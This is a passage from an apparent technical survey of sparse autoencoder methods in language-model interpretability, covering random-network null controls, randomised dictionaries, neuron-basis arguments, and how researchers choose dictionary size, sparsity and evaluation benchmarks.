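Most of the latents in the earlier comparisons came with a written description, such as "scientists" or "words starting with S". Descriptions can score well without being accurate, so one that fits the passages on which a latent is active does not necessarily show that the latent represents something in the network.

Suppose a latent is active only on drug dosages, and a language model describes it as "medical text". Researchers usually test a description on a mixture of passages that activate the latent and random passages that don't. If there are 50 of each, and only one of the random passages is medical, a judge relying on the description classifies 99 of the 100 correctly, even though most medical text doesn't activate the latent.

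Even an accurate description of a latent covers only the inputs that activate it, not what the network does with its direction. If the word "short" is in the input, some trace of it will probably remain in the activations, whether or not the network has computed anything from it. A latent that detects this trace will get an accurate description even if the network does nothing with the latent's direction.

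A null control measures how high a score would be without the property of interest. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on something that lacks that property, such as a network with random weights. If descriptions of the latents score 0.85 on the trained network and 0.84 on the random one, the 0.85 is almost no evidence that the latents reflect anything the network learned. It would be much stronger evidence if the random network scored 0.55.

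### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a version in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix
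- a version with the same kind of noise but the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents each token at the start
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with new random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that the model could not tell which token it had received

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5.

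On the largest model, the description scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the version with noise in place of embeddings scored near chance. On reconstruction measures, the random-weight versions were also generally closer to the trained version than to the noise version. The gap in description scores between trained and random-weight versions was wider for small models. This agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

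The trained model and the random-weight versions did differ on one measure. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model. In the random-weight versions it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly detected one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. High entropy alone does not show abstraction, though, because the version that used noise as embeddings had high entropy throughout.

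Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks score so well. One is that the input is already a sparse sum and a random network preserves it. Suppose the embeddings have the form $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of values, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

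$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse values $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so an SAE can still look for them.

The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial sparse sums and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. As expected, the SAEs needed much less activity to explain the sparse sums than to explain the noise equally well. They then passed both kinds of data through a random two-layer network and trained new SAEs on the outputs. The difference was much smaller, because the network had given even the noise a fairly sparse structure. Real word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network.

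Heap and colleagues don't decide whether random networks preserve the sparse structure of their input or add sparsity. Added sparsity cannot by itself explain the good descriptions, because a description can succeed only if a latent's activations depend consistently on the text. If a random network simply preserved its input's sparse structure, separate SAEs should find the same latents in it, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that almost no latents from a random GPT-2 reappeared across seeds. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so together they only weakly suggest that latents from random networks can be easy to describe even when other latents would also fit.

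The results show that a high average description score cannot establish that SAEs have learned something from trained networks, though they do not rule it out. The problem may be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of board games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

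### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In addition to their synthetic test, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training can only learn when to use each one.
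- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and training can only learn the activation threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

All versions were scored on reconstruction and on two tests of concepts. The probing test trains a simple classifier on the latent, or the five latents, whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept such as positive sentiment. The editing test encodes a token such as "Paris" and replaces some of its latent values with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select the latents. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The editing score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving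 the others.

These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

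Written descriptions of the latents had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs and that the usual metrics therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. "Match" is too strong, because across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The headline comparison also uses the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing, and no single restricted version does well on everything.

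The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the score for an edit that changes nothing, since it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. Relative to that baseline, the SAE with a frozen decoder gains only a quarter as much as the fully trained SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder gains about two-thirds as much. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the near-tie there shows only that none of the edits worked well.

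Single-latent probing scores the latent that best predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so the best one gets a respectable score even if the directions are random.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful of the restricted versions, but it is also the least random. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction $\mathbf{r}$ can still point partly towards a feature $\mathbf{w}$ that is perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$:

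$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{w}$$

The latent's cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of being able to point exactly at a given feature within its permitted range, but training can still align it substantially with the feature.

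Their stricter test weakens this objection. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 but the editing score fell only to 0.681. Most of the editing success therefore requires very little learning in the decoder.

Comparing soft-frozen dictionaries trained from different seeds would reveal the restriction, which the description score barely detects. If two such dictionaries both learned as much as they could about the same feature, their latents for it would have a cosine of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because their starting directions are almost perpendicular. None of these pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, although the written descriptions would score almost as well as those of a normal SAE.

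An observation about ordinary training led to the soft-frozen version. After 5 percent of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Ghosh and colleagues also found that reconstruction becomes good long before the latents settle.

### Removing and swapping matched latents

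Functional tests of single latents come closer to the question of whether two latents are equivalent. Suppose latent $i$ in one dictionary matches latent $j$ in another. To test them, a researcher first removes latent $i$ by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector, runs the rest of the network and records how much the output changes. The researcher then restores the original vector and swaps one latent for the other:

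$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{swap}} = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + f'_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}'_j$$

If the two latents are functionally equivalent, removing one changes the output, but replacing it with the other does not. Starting from the real activation vector instead of a reconstruction keeps both dictionaries' errors out of the result. The test needs a control, such as swapping in an unrelated latent that is active on the same input. It is informative only on inputs where removing the latent changes the output.

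Latents with similar directions can have different effects on the network's output. A small change to the activation vector changes an output score by approximately the dot product of that vector change with the gradient $\mathbf{g}$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Two latents of equal strength with directions $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{d}'$ then have effects proportional to $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}'$. If gradients pointed in random directions, the correlation between the two effects would equal the cosine between the latents' directions. One latent's effect would then account for 49 percent of the variance in the other's at a cosine of 0.7, and 90 percent at a cosine of 0.95.

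Real gradients are not random, so the agreement can be better or worse than this. Braun and colleagues found a direction along which GPT-2's activations vary a lot with hardly any effect on the output. Two latents that differ only along such a direction would have nearly the same effect on the output, however low their cosine. But if they differ along a direction to which the network is very sensitive, their effects could be quite different even at a cosine of 0.9.

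Zhang and Wang steered with two similar latents and found that their effects were closer than random gradients would suggest, but they tested only this one pair, from a single dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents to compare how much stable and unstable ones matter to GPT-2's predictions. Their test did not measure whether a latent and its match in another run have the same effect.

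### Several explanations for one small network

Even an explanation that fully reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one such part could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, different algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in several places.

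A two-neuron network shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is on:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

One researcher might interpret $h_1$ as "at least one input is on" and $h_2$ as "both are on", so that the network computes "at least one but not both". Another might interpret $h_1$ as the number of inputs that are on, from which the network subtracts 2 when that number reaches 2. Both accounts give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

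An intervention can distinguish the two accounts of $h_1$. When both inputs are on, $h_1$ is 2. If $h_1$ only means "at least one", changing it to 1 should make no difference, but the output falls from 0 to −1, as the counting account predicts. If the researcher records only whether the output is above 0.5, however, the answer is "no" before and after the change, which fits both accounts. A swap test on latents has the same limitation, because two latents can be equivalent for one set of inputs and one measure of the output but differ when the inputs or the measure change.

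Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a network. Disagreement between dictionaries then matters only when the dictionaries lead to different predictions. Researchers who want a true account of how the network works need stricter criteria than matching behaviour.

### The network's own neurons as a dictionary

Learned dictionaries also have a rival that needs no training. Language models contain feedforward blocks, also called MLPs, whose neurons each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Leaving out any constant offset, the output of a block is

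$$\mathbf{m}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

This has the same form as an SAE decoder, so the neurons are a dictionary with no reconstruction error and no dependence on a seed chosen by the interpretability researcher. The question is whether they are as sparse and understandable as latents.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neurons and latents as parts of circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains after this. Completeness is the share that remains when they instead fix the units in the circuit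 and leave the others unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures and were as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. (A neuron counts once for each token position where the circuit uses it.) Earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons, and this was part of why they favoured SAEs. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

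The main test covers only four sentence templates, with 40 test pairs each, and involves grammatical number, a simple property. It therefore shows that neurons can be an efficient basis for a circuit, but not that they always are.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the much broader argument that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now interprets it as a detector of V-shaped contours. He also found that improving the model's architecture, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent.

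Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

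Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job. The comparison with his 2023 project at OpenAI, which found 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, is also loose, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the network has not changed, most of the increase comes from better tools or a looser standard.

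*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, reports more demanding tests of neurons. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge using those descriptions predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

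That accuracy is measured relative to random text, so the "medical text" problem applies to it. Tigges and colleagues ran a second test that is harder to pass by accident. They disabled a neuron, had a model simulate its activation token by token from the description alone, and inserted the simulated values. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that their method could have repaired. An overly broad description would activate the neuron in the wrong places, so success depends on what the neuron does for the network as well as on the text that activates it.

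*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also emphasizes what a neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in two unrelated kinds of prompts, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automated description of when it activates never mentions John, but its output has a single function. Descriptions based on inputs can therefore make a unit look less interpretable than it is, just as they can make latents from a random network look more interpretable than they are.

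Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent related concepts.

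### Whether researchers still need learned dictionaries

If these results hold up, the original reason for training SAEs on MLP activity is much weaker. Using neurons avoids several of the problems described in earlier sections, since researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or a sparsity penalty, and everyone who studies the same network has the same list of units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

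However, the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads, where many SAEs are trained, have no neurons of their own. Clean neurons would also not remove superposition from the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron has its own meaning, the neurons' directions have to overlap, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

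A description in terms of neurons can also be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent, the level that Tigges and colleagues reported. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed 7.8 percent, which was still 320 neurons in each layer, compared with the 32 to 160 latents that the SAEs in this section use. The comparison is rough because the SAEs also leave a reconstruction error, which neurons don't have. A latent that combines several neurons could still be a useful summary if those neurons usually work together.

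Researchers also disagree about how close neurons come to having a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A null control would help here too, by comparing the share of neurons that have a single meaning with the share of random directions that pass the same test with the same tools. An SAE latent with a frozen encoder is very similar to a neuron with random input weights, and about 30 percent of such latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

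Neurons don't have to be the smallest units either. Cammarata trained versions of his image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that the network's width, which its designer chooses, determines how finely it divides a concept. Neurons are the units in which one network computes, but a wider network trained on the same data would divide the same concepts differently.

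## How researchers choose a dictionary

Researchers who use an SAE have to choose its layer, training text and design, as well as how many latents the dictionary should have and how many should be active at once. They make many of these choices by convention. Leask and colleagues, for example, trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on layer 8 because earlier work had used that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists common sizes for the residual stream: two to four times as many latents as dimensions in early layers, four to eight times in middle layers, and eight to 16 times in late ones. For TopK SAEs, $k$, the number of active latents, is usually between 32 and 150. These are only rules of thumb, and Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of about 1 million latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, more than 400 times as many.

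### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

Researchers usually compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lowest error at a given L0. They hold L0 equal because almost any dictionary reconstructs better when it can use more latents. They also measure loss recovered, the share of the network's predictive ability that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector:

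$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation vector set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 13.0, the reconstruction recovers 98 percent.

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty, doubling the size each time:

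| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Fall in error from previous size | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% | 98.0% |

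Each doubling of the dictionary size reduces the error, though by less each time. The smallest dictionary is at a slight disadvantage because it uses fewer latents per token (a lower L0). But the dictionaries with 12,288 and 98,304 latents have the same L0, and the larger one's error is still 22 percent lower.

The differences between dictionaries look small when measured by loss recovered, partly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. If the baseline instead replaces each activation vector with the average vector, the smallest dictionary recovers 87.6 percent and the largest, which is still the best, recovers 97.0 percent.

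More data would not reveal a natural point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. A larger dictionary can contain every latent of a smaller one and leave the rest unused, so its lowest possible error is never higher. *SAEBench* describes the extreme case, in which a dictionary with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 without offering any insight into the network. Finding a stopping point requires penalizing size, as selection by description length does.

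### Choosing the number of active latents

Comparing dictionaries at equal L0 can lead researchers to reject a correct dictionary if the L0 is too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated artificial data from 50 perpendicular, correlated features, with an average of 11 active per sample. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0.

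When an SAE's L0 is too low, a latent can partly make up for the latents the SAE can't use by including parts of correlated features. Features that tend not to occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". In a smaller test, they started training from the correct dictionary with L0 slightly too low, and training still moved the latents away from the true features, so the cause was the training objective rather than a poor initialization.

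It also matters whether training approaches the right L0 from above or below. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

For a real network, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best around that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

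The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best value, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in a Gemma dictionary seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

Researchers can also choose by run-to-run consistency. They train several SAEs from different seeds at each value of $k$ and keep the value at which the latents agree best. Song and colleagues used this rule to pick a setting for each type of SAE. The rule makes sense if agreement indicates that the SAEs have recovered the true features, as it did in their synthetic data when the dictionary was the right size.

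On real networks, choosing L0 by consistency often gives a much lower value than choosing it by decoder similarity. In the retraining studies on small models, TopK latents agreed better at smaller values of $k$, and Song and colleagues' rule gave $k = 20$ for Pythia-160M. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, using decoder similarity, found an L0 of about 200 on larger models. Because the models differ, these results do not directly contradict each other, but neither rule is a safe default.

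Selecting for consistency can also favor the wrong dictionary. When L0 is too low, latents mix features according to correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so retrained SAEs could agree closely on the same mixed latents. High agreement therefore does not show that a dictionary's individual latents are correct, although low agreement is a reason to distrust them. Greater consistency can also come with worse reconstruction, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for ReLU SAEs.

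### Scores on practical tests

*SAEBench* compares dictionaries on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Four of the measures are loss recovered, the accuracy of written descriptions, single-latent probing and feature absorption. The other four test whether changing a few latents affects only the intended concept. One is the editing test that moves Paris to Japan, and the other three work as follows:

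- The unlearning test suppresses latents that are active on biology text, then checks whether the model does worse on questions about dangerous biology but not on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when identifying professions. Researchers zero a few latents related to gender and measure whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions.
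- Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. Zeroing the latents for one class should harm that classifier and leave the others alone.

The rankings differ from those based on reconstruction. BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but large ones with an L0 above 200 were best at single-latent probing.

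Size and sparsity also affect the measures differently. These are the general trends for designs other than Matryoshka:

| Measure | With more latents | With a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Accuracy of descriptions | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse | Better |
| Removing a spurious correlation | Worse | Best at moderate values |

*SAEBench* suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, although scores on the editing and targeted perturbation tests were best at an L0 above 400. It does not combine the eight scores, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The scores cover only concepts with labelled data, and they may not carry over between models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M.

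A dictionary can score well on descriptions even if its latents miss many of the cases they should detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the latent. This share, the latent's sensitivity, averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased for all seven designs in the *SAEBench* collection, including Matryoshka.

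Human raters checked whether the new passages were fair tests by comparing them with the originals without knowing their source. Of the passages that had failed to activate a latent, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from its real examples. The figure for other real examples was 83 percent. Some latents may still respond to a narrow property that neither the language model nor the raters noticed. Larger dictionaries have more narrow latents, so this could explain part of the decline. The test also excluded 79 percent of latents in one of the largest dictionaries, mostly because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened.

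### Comparisons with simple probes

The benchmark shows which SAE is best at a task, but not whether the task needs an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They used five standard methods to train classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations, and trained others on Gemma Scope latents. For each task, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

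When SAE classifiers were among the options, this procedure selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs did not help on average when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. They often did worse than a simple probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. A higher L0 did help, but the number of latents in the dictionary made little difference, so even a clear task score did not identify a best size.

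SAE classifiers are easier to inspect, which can help explain their errors. One classifier for the phrase "living room" relied on eight latents, including one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved the classifier's performance on texts unlike its training data.

Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the findings can be compatible because the studies used different baselines. A classifier that combines latents from every token has more information than a probe that uses only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also gave their probes every token, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

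*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found no advantage for SAE latents over raw activations on eight text-classification datasets, where both scored 92.21. A slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each input scored higher than both. Sparse codes may therefore be useful for classification even though the SAE's one-step encoder does not produce the best ones.

### Five criteria for a good dictionary

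Zhang and Wang object that researchers keep adding measures without first stating what a dictionary is for. They start from attribution, which assigns responsibility for a model's output to parts of its input or computation. If a model completes the classic syllogism about Socrates being mortal, attributing its answer to the word "Socrates" does not reveal whether it used the name, the grammatical subject, the logical role or the capital letter. Attribution is clear only if each unit stands for one concept and each concept has one unit. They derive four criteria from this requirement and add a fifth so that people can understand the result:

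- Non-redundancy means that no two latents represent the same concept.
- Completeness means that every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity means that no latent represents several unrelated concepts.
- The absence of dead latents means that every latent represents something.
- Per-input sparsity means that few latents are active at once, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

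The first four require the number of latents, $m$, to equal the number of concepts, $n$. If $m$ is smaller, the dictionary must omit or combine some concepts. If $m$ is larger, some latents must be dead or redundant. Zhang and Wang call this the granularity problem.

If training were perfect, a researcher could find $n$ by enlarging the dictionary until dead or redundant latents appeared, but imperfect training produces such latents too early. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, for example, was incomplete even though most of its latents were dead.

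Better training would not be enough either, because $n$ depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the dictionary of six latents and the dictionary of nine combinations both reconstruct every input and have no dead latents. If the six directions are perpendicular and have equal lengths, the "blue square" and "blue circle" latents have a cosine of 0.5, below the usual threshold for redundancy. Each dictionary also meets the one-concept criterion when judged by its own list of concepts. Only the sparsity criterion separates them, and it favours the nine combinations.

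More than one dictionary can therefore meet all five criteria. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that monosemanticity can be tested only against a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The criteria are more useful for finding faults in a dictionary than for choosing the right size.

Sparsity and monosemanticity may conflict during training. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found that activation was more concentrated in a few dominant latents when fewer latents were active (a lower L0), in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE size and design. Dominant latents are on average slightly harder to describe, so enforcing sparsity might reduce monosemanticity. However, some of this concentration is arithmetic, because each active latent tends to have a larger share of the total when fewer are active.

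### One dictionary or one for each task

Leask and colleagues recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that best suits the task. This advice does not assume that a correct dictionary exists, and it fits the *SAEBench* results, in which the best settings differ from test to test. A researcher who wants a general "starts with S" latent and one who wants a latent for a particular word may reasonably choose different dictionaries.

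Choosing a dictionary by its performance on a task requires a way to score that performance. If the researcher already has labelled examples, a simple probe may work as well as an SAE, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests considering supervised methods for concepts known in advance. SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, and no such score exists for those. Trying many dictionaries also makes it easier to find an expected latent by chance, so the researcher should confirm the result on data not used to choose the dictionary.

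Song and colleagues argue that researchers should seek a single reproducible dictionary. Describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers could reuse the descriptions if retraining produced the same latents. Other teams could also check a reported finding by training their own SAE. Reproducibility matters even more when the training data are private, because outsiders cannot inspect the data to see whether a latent reflects a real pattern. Song and colleagues add that steering, unlearning and similar applications already rely on latents being well-defined objects, which is risky if another training run would produce different ones.

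Their measure cannot identify a single best dictionary, though, because it only compares dictionaries of the same size trained on the same data. Even if the latents were perfectly reproducible at every size, each size would still have its own dictionary. Researchers could share descriptions by agreeing on one public dictionary, but those descriptions would then reflect whatever was arbitrary in its training run.

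Researchers can choose a dictionary to suit their task and still require consistency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting both reconstruction error and stability across seeds, and giving more weight to findings that recur across designs. It also warns that a difference between two designs means little if it is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its researchers wanted a short list of the kinds of steps a model takes when it reasons, so they trained a dictionary of only 15 latents on activations that represented whole sentences. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents matched between runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.886. However, a dictionary this small cannot describe everything the model represents.

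## Parsimony as a test of which features are real

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. If that rule worked for dictionaries, researchers could train many of them, keep the simplest one that reconstructs the activations well, and treat its latents as the network's real features. But "simplest" could mean the fewest latents active on each input, the fewest latents in all, or the shortest total description in bits.

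The three can conflict. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the nine combined latents are simpler per input, but the six separate ones are simpler overall. SAE training rewards only simplicity per input, and researchers usually fix the number of latents in advance. Counting bits measures both kinds of simplicity on the same scale.

### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete statement of them, including the explanation itself. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs by imagining a sender who transmits a network's activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits a code for each vector (the activation values of its latents) and, once only, the decoder that turns codes back into vectors. The description length of $n$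 vectors is then

$$\text{DL} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} |\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_j)| + |D|$$

where the vertical bars stand for a number of bits and $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions. The encoder adds nothing, because the friend never needs it. Since SAEs lose some information, the comparison also needs a fixed standard of accuracy. The researcher chooses a tolerance for the error, and the best SAE is the one with the shortest description among those that stay within it.

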